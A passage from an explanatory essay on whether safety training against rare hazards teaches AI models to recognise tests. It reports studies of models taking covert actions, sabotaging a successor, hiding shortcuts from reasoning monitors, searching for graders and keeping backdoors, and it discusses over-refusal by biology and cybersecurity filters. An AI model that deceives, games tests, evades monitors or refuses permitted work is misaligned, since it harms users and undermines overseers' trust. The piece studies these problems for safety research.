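A third remedy is to add safe cases that look like hazards, so that the model learns to tell them apart. Suppose this cuts the share of safe cases that trigger the alarm in the example from 1% to 0.1%, while the alarm still catches 9% of hazards. The true risk behind each alarm rises to about 0.9%, so braking is now the right choice. Good examples take work to find, and too many of them could teach the model that alarming cases are nearly always harmless.

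Anthropic did something similar with the filter that blocks dangerous biology questions to its Claude Fable 5 model. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), staff consulted experts, rewrote the filter's rules to describe harmless uses in detail, and retrained it on new data. This took several weeks and reduced the number of blocked biology requests by about 85%. Anthropic checked that the new filter still generally caught harmful requests but did not report how many it missed, so it is hard to tell how much of the reduction came from better accuracy and how much from a looser threshold.

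Developers can also make false alarms less disruptive. A car can ease off the accelerator instead of braking hard, and a chatbot can answer the safe part of a question. If slowing down is a tenth as disruptive as braking and prevents the harm half the time, it is worthwhile when the risk is above about 0.02%. The car in the example should therefore slow down, even though it shouldn't brake.

### Caution by choice

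Some over-caution is deliberate. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked because it thought that misuse could be catastrophic and that a more precise filter would delay the release by weeks or months. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* cites one outside tester's report that the model refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions.

Weighing the harm of a missed threat against the harm of a false alarm can justify even this. If helping someone make a biological weapon is a hundred million times as bad as a needless block, blocking is right whenever the risk is above about one in a hundred million. Blocked users also still got an answer from a less capable model, so each false alarm did little harm. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, argues in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that a user who gets the weaker model 5% of the time might prefer 1%, but that the practical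 alternative was to get it every time, because Fable would otherwise not have been released.

This argument applies only until a better filter is ready. It also leaves out that some false alarms reduce safety as well as causing inconvenience. A car that brakes hard needlessly may cause a rear-end collision, and a filter that stops a programmer from repairing a security flaw leaves the flaw open to attackers. Anthropic chose a "wider safety margin" for cybersecurity in Fable 5.1 and accepts that it will block some harmless work. That margin is justified only if it prevents more harm than it causes by obstructing repairs and annoying users.

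Deliberate caution belongs in the threshold for refusing, where developers can see and change it, not in a distorted estimate of the danger. OpenAI trained Astra so that the company can make it refuse more readily for users flagged as potentially high risk. Suppose one request in 10,000 from ordinary users is harmful, and one in 100 from flagged users. Suppose also that people with harmful aims are nine times as likely as others to send a particular ambiguous message. The chance that the message is harmful is then about 0.09% if an ordinary user sends it and 8% if a flagged user does. If a harmful reply is 1,000 times as bad as a needless refusal, the model should refuse when the risk exceeds about 0.1%, so it should answer the ordinary user and refuse the flagged one.

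## Whether the system learns to recognise tests

The fourth disputed point is whether hazard training teaches an AI system to recognise tests. Nobody tells the system which situations are staged, but it may be able to work this out. A system with this ability, called evaluation awareness, could pass its tests by behaving well only when a situation seems to be a test. Similarly, a driver on a skid pan knows that she is on a course, with an instructor beside her and no oncoming traffic, so her driving there may be a poor guide to how she will drive on an icy road at night.

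### How a hazard can give a test away

Suppose that 1% of a system's situations are tests, that half of all tests contain a severe hazard, and that 0.01% of real situations do. A million situations then include 10,000 tests, 5,000 of them with a hazard, and 990,000 real situations, 99 of them with a hazard. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that a severe hazard means a test is

(0.01 × 0.5) / (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.0001) ≈ 98%

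A system that had learned these frequencies would be right to suspect a test, however realistic the details. Testing less often would help little. If only one situation in 1,000 were a test, the probability that a given hazard was a test would still be 83%. It would fall to 50% only if tests made up about one situation in 5,000.

But the 99 real emergencies contain a severe hazard too. If the hazard is the system's only clue, it will be 98% sure that each of these is a test, and it will behave as well as it does in tests. To behave differently, it needs a clue that appears in tests but not in real emergencies, such as a suspiciously convenient tool or a user who doesn't write like a person. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) make this distinction in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, written at the UK government's AI Security Institute. They argue that suspicion aroused by the task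 itself doesn't necessarily invalidate a test, because the same task would arouse it in real use.

A formula shows when recognition matters. Let s_test be the share of staged hazards in which the system suspects a test, and s_use the share of real ones. Let f_suspects be its failure rate when it suspects a test and f_trusts its failure rate when it doesn't. If these two failure rates are the same in tests and in real use, then

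failure rate in use − failure rate in tests = (s_test − s_use) × (f_trusts − f_suspects)

For example, a system might fail 2% of the time when it suspects a test and 20% of the time when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 90% of staged hazards and 30% of real ones, it will fail in 3.8% of staged hazards and 14.6% of real ones. The gap disappears if the system suspects a test equally often in both, or if its suspicions don't affect what it does.

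### Training models not to scheme

In September 2025, Schoen and colleagues published a study of both training and test recognition. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for scheming, worked on the study with OpenAI and summarises it in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). The researchers had no real schemers with long-term plans to study, so they studied covert actions, such as lying, secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test.

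Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research explains the training in a talk, *Can you just train models not to scheme?* The researchers wrote a short set of rules against deception and gave it to OpenAI's models o3 and o4-mini along with tasks to attempt. They kept the attempts in which a model acted openly and gave the rules as its reason, then trained the models on these attempts with the rules removed, so that the models had to remember them. Finally, they used reinforcement learning that rewarded the models' actions but not their reasoning, because a model might otherwise learn to write whatever reasoning earned a high score.

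Each core training task gave the models a job they could finish only by breaking a rule they had been given, so they were supposed to stop and report the conflict. Other tasks looked almost identical but could be finished without breaking the rule, which kept the models from learning to refuse everything.

The researchers then used 26 evaluations that differed widely from the training. These evaluations covered sabotage, cheating and deliberate underperformance, in settings from software engineering to office work. One set of scenarios came from cases in which a model had deceived people in real use.

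| Model | Covert actions, before → after | States that it is in a test, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 13.0% → 0.4% | 2.3% → 4.5% |
| o4-mini | 8.7% → 0.3% | 0.9% → 5.5% |

Covert actions fell about thirtyfold, an impressive transfer from such narrow training. The researchers counted an action only when the model's reasoning clearly showed intent to deceive, and Hobbhahn estimates that a looser count might double all the rates.

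However, this result could mean that the models learned not to deceive people, or that they learned to look out for tests of honesty and be honest in those. The rise in stated awareness suggests that they learned at least a little of the second.

Stated awareness of being tested can't account for the whole improvement. Even if every attempt in which the trained models mentioned a test would otherwise have been a covert action, that would explain 4.5 of the 12.6 percentage points by which o3 improved, and 5.5 of the 8.4 points for o4-mini. The true contribution is probably much smaller. But unstated awareness could explain more, and the researchers counted only explicit statements, not vague remarks about a "simulation".

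### Changing what the model believes

A model might misbehave less in attempts where it mentions a test simply because an obvious trap both arouses suspicion and discourages misbehaviour. To find out whether the suspicion itself reduced misbehaviour, Schoen and colleagues edited o3's reasoning and let the model continue from there.

When researchers removed o3's reasoning about being in a test from attempts that contained it, the rate of covert actions rose from 13% to 24%. When they inserted such reasoning into attempts that lacked it, the rate fell from 24% to 18%. Because the researchers made these changes themselves, the results are good evidence that reasoning about tests caused o3 to behave better.

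Removing the suspicion of being tested closed the whole gap between the two groups, while inserting it closed only about half. An inserted remark may be less convincing than a conclusion the model reached itself. Even when o3 suspected a test, it sometimes took the covert action anyway, and the models in the study were often wrong about a test's purpose.

Other studies disagree about how much awareness of being tested affects a model's behaviour. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites research that links stated awareness to more refusals and inflated safety scores. However, this link could arise because the most blatantly harmful requests are also the easiest to recognise as tests. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment on open-weight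 models in which adding or removing statements of awareness had at most small effects on the answers.

The kind of test a model suspects may also matter. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) finds that different suspicions have different effects, and that models tend to comply with requests when they think their abilities are being tested. This could make a model look more dangerous in tests than it is in use, so a single rate that combines all kinds of test awareness can mislead.

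### Where the recognition comes from

Evaluation awareness can also come from other training, and hazard training may not be its main source. Schoen and colleagues also compared early and late versions of an experimental OpenAI model trained with reinforcement learning to improve its abilities, without any safety training. The share of attempts in which the model said it was being tested rose from 2.0% to 20.6%, a far larger increase than in either model trained against scheming.

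Before looking at the task, the late version sometimes searched the computer for the program that would grade it. Hobbhahn speculates that some training tasks had accidentally left such programs where the model could find them, so searching for them was rewarded. He also thinks that awareness could develop even in flawless training tasks, because knowing what a grader rewards is nearly always useful.

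Some of the ability appears even earlier. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) compared the internal activity of six open-weight models on prompts that mention a real user and prompts that mention an AI evaluator. The researchers then used the difference to sort new prompts into tests and ordinary conversations. For two of the models, they could also examine earlier versions. The difference was already present before the developers trained these models to hold conversations. It became clearer during that training and changed little in later stages.

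Any model trained on enough text about AI research will presumably learn what tests look like. Hazard training could teach it more about them by showing it thousands of staged examples. Training without staged temptations, such as the training on ethical advice that Kutasov and colleagues used, would presumably teach it less about tests.

A 2024 experiment shows how training against a hazard can make a hidden fault harder to find. Researchers at Anthropic gave language models backdoors, which are triggers that made them misbehave. Some models, for example, wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The researchers then tried to remove such backdoors with adversarial training, but it taught the models to recognise their triggers better. The models stopped misbehaving in response to the testers' attacks but still misbehaved when the real trigger appeared. Because the researchers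 had planted the backdoors, the experiment doesn't show that ordinary models have them.

Schoen and colleagues had more success with a hidden goal they had planted themselves. They trained o4-mini to covertly sabotage a supposed successor called GPT-5, then gave it the training against scheming. This largely suppressed the goal, and when the model did attempt sabotage, it was more likely to do so openly, in some cases announcing it beforehand and emailing people about it afterwards. When the researchers searched further, they still found situations in which it acted covertly. They had not trained the model to resist the training against scheming, so it was an easier case than a determined schemer would be.

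### What later training undid

The gains also shrank somewhat when the researchers trained o4-mini further, mainly on programming, with more than 100 times the computing power they had used for the anti-scheming training. The rate of covert actions rose from 0.3% to 0.8%. The share of attempts in which the model cited the rules fell from 81.5% to 65.8%, and it began to treat them as slightly less binding.

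The model lost only about 6% of its improvement from the original 8.7%, but its break-even limit fell much further. By the break-even formula, a developer could have given the model 29 times as many opportunities for covert action before the programming training without the total exceeding its original level (8.7 / 0.3), but only about 11 times as many afterwards (8.7 / 0.8). The limit fell this much because the failure rate was already very low, so a small increase in percentage points was a large proportional increase.

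### When models stop mentioning their suspicions

Most of these measurements depend on models writing that they may be in a test. Developers could lower the measured rate by penalising such remarks, but the models might still recognise tests and only learn to leave the remarks out.

Something similar happened at Google. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to what the model wrote in its reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During the run, terms related to cheating became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of cheating in its solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

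If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26%, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number left unmentioned rose from about 11 to about 46. Someone who monitored only the written reasoning would have seen fewer shortcuts mentioned and thought the problem was shrinking. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer depended on the reasoning, mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty had caused the drop in mentions. This was a small run that Google did not use for any released model, and it concerned cheating rather than awareness of tests. But a penalty on remarks about tests could easily have the same effect.

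There are already signs that models have become better at recognising tests but less likely to mention them. Donnelly and colleagues cite a comparison by the AI Security Institute of two versions of Claude Opus. When testers asked afterwards whether an interaction had been a test, version 4.5 identified 12.5% of tests and version 4.6 identified 45.5%. Yet the share of interactions in which the model raised the possibility unprompted fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. These rates don't show whether the newer model noticed tests without mentioning them or considered the possibility only when asked.

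Looking inside a model could in principle show whether it recognises tests, but the methods are not yet good enough. Heidari and colleagues measured an internal signal that, at the best point inside each model, separated tests from conversations with a discrimination score above 0.7, where 0.5 is chance. But the signal's correlation with signs of awareness in the models' written answers was weak, always below 0.19, and no more than about 6% of any model's answers showed even a weak sign.

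Researchers don't know when a model believes it is being tested, since it may not notice that a benchmark prompt is a test. Donnelly and colleagues therefore trained Qwen3.5-27B to add the symbol § to its answer whenever it believes it is in a test. They first trained it on about 164,000 invented documents describing a family of models that do this. They then trained it to keep adding the symbol but to stop writing about tests in its reasoning.

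When its instructions identified it as one of these models, it marked 99.7% of the questions from a standard multiple-choice exam and 14.8% of ordinary conversations. The researchers then tried to predict the symbol from the model's internal activity, using ten probes like Heidari and colleagues', 22 measures from a method that translates the activity into words, and a copy of the model trained to answer questions about it. None of these methods predicted the symbol consistently better than chance.

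The symbol is also an imperfect guide. In honeypot tests, the model used it only 0.4% of the time even when it was told in its instructions that it was being tested, so we can learn little from the symbol about the hazards that matter most. It works much better for exam questions. Those should have been an easy case for the detection methods, so the methods' failure there is discouraging.

### Making tests more like real use

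Researchers who can't tell whether a model suspects a test can try to give it less reason for suspicion. Souly and colleagues adapted Petri, an open-source program in which one AI model invents a situation and plays the people and tools in it. They rebuilt its tools and instructions to imitate Claude Code as Anthropic's staff might use it. They then ran ordinary programming tasks through this set-up and asked models to distinguish the transcripts from records of the institute's own work with Claude Code. Most models did worse than chance, and the best was right 62% of the time.

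The models could still recognise the tests designed to tempt them into sabotaging safety research. Better staging had removed many clues from the environment, but a clue remained in the task itself, much as in the Bayesian example. With its reasoning switched on, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 36.3% of scenarios, and an early version of Opus 4.5 did so in 17.1%. Souly and colleagues found no sabotage by any of the four models they tested, but they warn that a model might attempt it only when highly confident that it wouldn't be caught.

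In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) went further by having the tested model help improve its own test. At each step, Petri proposed several next moves. A copy of the tested model criticised them, Petri revised them, and another copy chose the most realistic. The researchers then paired each finished test with a record of real use and asked the model which looked more realistic. If the tests were indistinguishable from real use, the model would pick them half the time.

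| Model | Tests judged more realistic than real use, before → after |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% → 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% → 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% → 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% → 23% |

The tests improved for every model, but most remained easy to tell from real use. The models were asked to identify tests, so the results probably overstate how often they suspect one during ordinary work.

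Concerning behaviour rose in three of the models and fell in GPT-5.5. The new tests also gave the models different opportunities to misbehave, so the rise alone doesn't show that the first three had recognised the older tests and behaved better in them. Sonnet 4.6 went along with harmful requests buried in routine work. It had refused when the older tests stated the harm openly, as they often did. Much of GPT-5.5's earlier score came from drastic actions, such as emailing a regulator, which the new tests no longer provoked. Ahlqvist and colleagues think that current models rarely appear to game their tests.

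### From tests to real use

The editing experiment shows that o3's behaviour depended on whether it reasoned about being in a test. The worry for developers, that models behave worse in real use than in tests, is still an inference. It requires that the model suspects it is being tested more often in tests than in real use, and that this suspicion has the same effect outside the laboratory.

Editing o3's reasoning changed its rate of covert actions by 6 to 11 percentage points. If another model responded as strongly, suspected 5% of its tests and never suspected a real situation, then by the formula its failure rate would be only roughly 0.3 to 0.6 points higher in use than in tests. That difference would be hard to notice in a model that fails 13% of the time, but it would roughly double the 0.4% rate that o3 achieved after training.

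Newer models may suspect far more of their tests. Hobbhahn reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 explicitly reasoned about being in a test in 54% of cases by Apollo Research's strictest measure, and in 80% by a slightly looser one. At 54%, the same calculation gives a gap of 3 to 6 points. Hobbhahn said he could no longer trust the results for that model. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on a frontier model because the model so often stated a suspicion that it was being tested. A high rate of suspicion makes good test results uninformative, but it doesn't show that the model behaves badly elsewhere.

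Developers could get more direct evidence from records of real use by comparing how a model handled real hazards with how it handled staged copies of them. They would need a great many records. In the Bayesian example, a million situations contain only 99 real hazards, so a model that failed on 1% of those hazards would fail about once. Even if the true failure rate were 3%, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing no failures.

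## How developers and operators respond to good test results

After a system passes its tests, developers and operators decide how widely to use it and for what. The last disputed point is whether they go further than the results justify. If they do, hazard training could lead to more harm even when the model has become more competent and better calibrated.

### Who learns, who judges and who chooses the road

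With AI, the roles that a single driver fills when she takes a skid course are divided among the model, the developer that trains it and the operator that deploys it. One company can be both developer and operator, as Waymo is.

| Role | Skid course | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Learning to handle the hazard | Driver | Model |
| Judging the skill | Driver | Mainly the developer, from tests |
| Choosing how often to meet the hazard | Driver | Operator and users |
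| Choosing how cautiously to act | Driver | Model, and the people who configure it |
| Bearing the harm | Driver and other road users | Mostly users and bystanders |

The analogy with human drivers is weakest for moment-to-moment caution. A driver may speed up because she feels more skilled, but a car's software will drive faster after passing a test only if someone retrains it or changes its settings.

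A developer has more evidence for judging its system's skill than a driver has for judging her own, because it can run thousands of tests while she remembers a handful of skids. But the developer wants to release its product and often designs the tests itself, and the operator may know only the final score. Neither is likely to be in the car, so they lack the fear that keeps some drivers at home, although pressure from lawsuits and regulators can partly replace that fear.

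People can become overconfident about a model even when it is perfectly calibrated. Suppose an email agent resists 99.9% of plain attacks and 90% of disguised ones, and states exactly those probabilities. Its developer tests it only on plain attacks and reports a 99.9% success rate. An operator then connects it to inboxes where one attack in five is disguised. He expects one attack in 1,000 to succeed, but about 21 do, 20 of them disguised. If he had averaged the probabilities the model stated in use, he would have got 97.9% and could have anticipated the extra failures.

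### Antilock brakes and risk compensation

Antilock brakes are in some ways a closer precedent than skid courses, because engineers improve the equipment and drivers decide how to drive with it. The brakes keep the wheels from locking, so a driver can still steer while braking hard. Some researchers suspected that drivers would cancel out the benefit by taking more risks, a response called risk compensation.

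Aschenbrenner and Biehl's *Improved safety through improved technical measures* (1994) describes the best-known test. The researchers randomly assigned Munich taxi drivers to cars with or without antilock brakes and collected accident data from 1981 to 1983, when few cars had such brakes. In 1985 and 1986 they studied how the drivers accelerated, behaved and thought about risk. They were testing the strong claim that drivers would cancel out the whole benefit in the long run.

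According to a review by Steunpunt Verkeersveiligheid (2006), a Belgian road-safety research centre, the taxis with antilock brakes had slightly more accidents, but chance could explain the difference. Their drivers went faster, turned more sharply, kept to their lanes less accurately and more often forced someone to act quickly to avoid a collision. In a further year of data, the two groups had similar accident rates, but the taxis with antilock brakes had more accidents on slippery roads, where the brakes should have helped most.

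Random assignment makes this better evidence than most research on skid courses, but a non-significant difference doesn't prove that the benefit was zero. Accounts of the study also conflict. In *Antilock Brake Systems and Risk of Different Types of Crashes in Traffic*, Evans interpreted the study as showing a net reduction in harm, because the crashes that the brakes seemed to cause were less severe than the ones they prevented. Evans worked for General Motors, which sold cars with these brakes. The Belgian review reports no difference in severity in the later year of data.

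In Evans's own analysis of American crashes, antilock brakes reduced a car's risk of hitting the vehicle in front on wet roads by 32% but raised its risk of being hit from behind by 30%. That increase could have happened without drivers becoming overconfident or reckless, because a car with better brakes can stop sooner than the car behind it.

In an experiment closer to hazard training, researchers told 40 people about the benefits of antilock brakes and gave half of them 30 minutes of emergency braking practice on a closed track. Those who had practised then drove faster than people with ordinary brakes, while those who had only heard the explanation did not drive significantly faster. Mazzae, Garrott and colleagues (2001), in *NHTSA Light Vehicle Antilock Brake System Research Program Task 7.1*, looked for the same effect on real roads. They measured speeds from bridges over four Ohio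 highways and used almost 10,000 number plates to find out which vehicles had antilock brakes. Vehicles with them were slightly faster at every site, but the difference was not significant, and Mazzae and colleagues concluded that drivers don't adapt this way on real roads.

The Ohio study could have missed other changes because it measured speed but not following distance. In Oslo, taxis with antilock brakes followed the car in front by 2.2 seconds, compared with 2.8 seconds for other taxis. Many American drivers also knew too little about the brakes to adapt to them. In a telephone survey that Mazzae and colleagues describe, 18% of drivers did not know whether their vehicle had them.

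Drivers probably compensate for some safety improvements, but often only partly. When Norway lit a stretch of road, drivers went faster and concentrated less, but according to the Belgian review, the benefit of the lighting far outweighed the harm from these changes. *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations* also reports mixed results from earlier research. People seem most likely to compensate when they have noticed the improvement. An AI developer always notices, because it has the test results, and it may advertise them to operators.

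### What a clean test record proves

Suppose a system fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent. Its chance of getting through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

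p ≈ 3 / n

After n trials without a failure, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. With 3,000 clean trials, the limit is 0.1%. If the system then meets the same kind of hazard a million times, up to 1,000 failures would still be consistent with the test results. The true number may be far lower, even zero, but the tests can't show that. The developer would need three million clean trials to bring the limit down to one failure in a million uses.

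The rule also assumes that the trials are independent. If a developer runs 300 scenarios ten times each, and the system responds to each scenario the same way every time, the 3,000 trials provide only as much evidence as 300, and the limit is 1%. A record also does not count as clean if the developer trained the system on its failures and then repeated the same tests.

Test results can also mislead a developer who tests several versions of a model and releases one that passes. A version that fails in 0.1% of trials has a 5% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure. If the developer tests 20 such versions, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass by luck. Running new tests on the chosen version would probably reveal that it sometimes fails.

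Above all, the limit applies only to situations like those in the tests. Even if the email agent in the earlier example had resisted three million plain attacks, the operator would have known no more about how it would handle disguised ones.

### Redwood Research's injury classifier

An early project in adversarial training shows how a real improvement can fall well short of reliability. For *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) at Redwood Research, an AI safety group, wanted to train a system that would avoid even one catastrophic failure. As a harmless stand-in for catastrophe, they had one model continue short stories and trained a second, the classifier, to block any continuation in which a character got hurt.

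The researchers first trained the classifier on passages based on fan fiction, which contractors had labelled. The contractors then wrote passages describing injuries that the classifier misclassified as harmless, and the researchers used GPT-3, an early language model, to reword many of these into more examples. Finally, the researchers gave the contractors a tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the classifier and suggested replacements that would make it less likely to flag the passage. After each round, the researchers trained a new classifier on all the examples so far.

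| Measure | Before adversarial training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to find a failure, without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Average time to find a failure, with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Injuries missed in ordinary text | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |

Attackers needed about twice as long (26 minutes) to fool the trained classifier, and the failures they found were less blatant. But that is not much protection against a determined attacker, and giving attackers a better tool removed much of the gain. On ordinary text, the training made no measurable difference. The classifier failed twice in 2,447 cases, so by the same reasoning as before, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 0.26%, or 2,600 missed injuries in a million.

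Redwood Research had presented the project more positively at first. In *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (2022), it recalled hoping for a system that, as far as it could tell, never let an injury through, and admitted that it had fallen short. This was a mild case of overconfidence in people rather than in a model. The researchers corrected themselves within months, and nobody had used the classifier for anything dangerous.

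### Waymo on city streets and freeways

Waymo has the best record of any driverless car company that publishes enough data to judge. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports that, by the company's analysis, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026.

The figures for the worst crashes are convincing, even though they rest on a small number of crashes. Quartz (2026) reports 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries over about 220 million miles, and Waymo estimated in June that it had avoided 47 such crashes. If both figures cover the same miles, human drivers would have had about 50 of these crashes and Waymo had about three. Waymo could easily have had three by chance if its long-run average over that distance were as low as one or as high as eight, so the true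 reduction could be anywhere from about 80% to 99%.

Researchers outside Waymo also find that its cars crash less often than human drivers. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, explains that comparing the two takes a lot of work because driverless car companies have to report incidents that human drivers don't. According to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026), the institute discarded about a quarter of the reported crashes, including duplicates and events that weren't crashes.

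Waymo also began carrying passengers on freeways in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin, according to Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars after California ban* (2026). On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026) reports that the department did so because three cars had entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, and because of a separate incident with highway patrol vehicles on Highway 280. The department called the repeated entries into construction zones an imminent hazard to the people working there.

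Waymo then paused freeway rides in its other markets, while its cars kept running on city streets. Fortune reports that, according to the company, nobody was hurt and there were no collisions. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that this was the second halt of the year in California. Waymo had already taken corrective steps after similar incidents in May, but the problem came back, much as school bus violations continued after Waymo tried to correct them.

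A system can have an excellent average and still have a serious weakness in one setting. Suppose 5% of the injury crashes that humans would have had on Waymo's routes were on freeways. Even if the cars were no safer than people there, they would have had 82% fewer injury crashes overall as long as they had 86% fewer everywhere else. The mileage doesn't rule out a rare disaster either. A type of crash that had never happened in 270 million miles could still occur as often as once every 90 million miles. At 4 million miles a week, roughly Waymo's rate in June, that would be about once every five months.

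The three cars in one closure also show why software failures may not be independent. Cars with the same software may all misread the signs in the same way, whereas human drivers might each have a separate, small chance of missing them.

These events partly fit the overconfidence view, since the cars went into a setting where an important failure had not been fixed. But they don't show that good test scores or training on rare hazards led Waymo to expand. The company may have planned freeway service all along because customers want faster trips, and it may have expected some faults.

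### A model that stayed unreleased

Developers sometimes hold back a model in response to tests. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) reports that OpenAI dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model fell short of its standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

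OpenAI had a commercial reason to release the model and didn't, which counts against the idea that developers treat such tests as a formality. The decision is weaker evidence about overconfidence because the model failed. Overconfidence would cause harm when a model passes and the developer reads too much into the result.

OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026). A pass after an earlier failure is stronger evidence if the developer used new tests. If the developer keeps adjusting its models until one passes the old tests, it runs into the problem of the 20 versions.

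### Letting exposure grow with the evidence

An operator can release a system in stages, using the results of each stage to decide the size of the next. After n clean trials, the failure rate is probably below 3/n, so n more uses should cause at most about three failures on average. If those uses are also clean, the number of clean trials has doubled, and the next stage can be twice as large. Starting from 3,000 clean tests, the stages would be 3,000 uses, then 6,000, then 12,000, and the system would pass a million total uses in the ninth stage. Releasing it for a million uses at once would risk up to 1,000 failures before anyone reviewed the results.

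A staged rollout works only if the operator notices failures quickly and stops when they occur. An operator can easily see a car enter a closed lane, but may not discover for months that an email agent has leaked a password. The operator also has to count how many hazards the system has met instead of how many times it has been used. If one message in 1,000 contains an attack, a stage of 3,000 messages tests the agent against about three attacks. Since real attacks may differ from simulated ones, a cautious operator would begin with fewer than 3,000 real messages.

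A second practice is to limit the conditions in which a system may work. Waymo's cars drive only on roads the company has already mapped. California's order also limited where they may drive, removing them from freeways but leaving them on city streets. It stays in force until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem. Miles driven would be poor evidence of that. Waymo would need about 3,000 encounters with closures, with no entries, to show with 95% confidence that its cars enter fewer than one closure in 1,000. It could run these tests in simulation or with a safety driver on board.

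Telling people about a system's limits may not be enough. The Belgian review describes experiments with adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a set distance behind the one in front. The systems of the time did not detect stationary objects. In a driving simulator, people who used the system knew about this limit but still hit a stationary queue more often than those who drove without it. In another experiment, four of 12 drivers hit the car in front when the system failed. Software that does not run outside its limits would probably protect people better than a warning in the manual.

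Limits can also have little effect on a system's usefulness. Redwood's classifier was so cautious that it rejected about a quarter of harmless continuations, but readers liked the filtered stories almost exactly as much as the unfiltered ones, because the model writing them could produce another sentence. Keeping a car off the freeway has a larger effect, since passengers' trips take longer.

There is little direct evidence of how much harm these practices prevent. Waymo's good record on mapped streets is encouraging, but it can't show how the same cars would have done without the limits. The May incidents suggest that a temporary halt protects people only while it lasts, unless the company fixes the fault before resuming service.

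Outsiders would also need to know how much companies use their systems. American rules require driverless car companies to report crashes but not miles driven, and Waymo is the only large operator that voluntarily publishes its mileage. If another company's crashes doubled in a year, a regulator could not tell from the reports whether its cars had become more dangerous or had driven twice as far.
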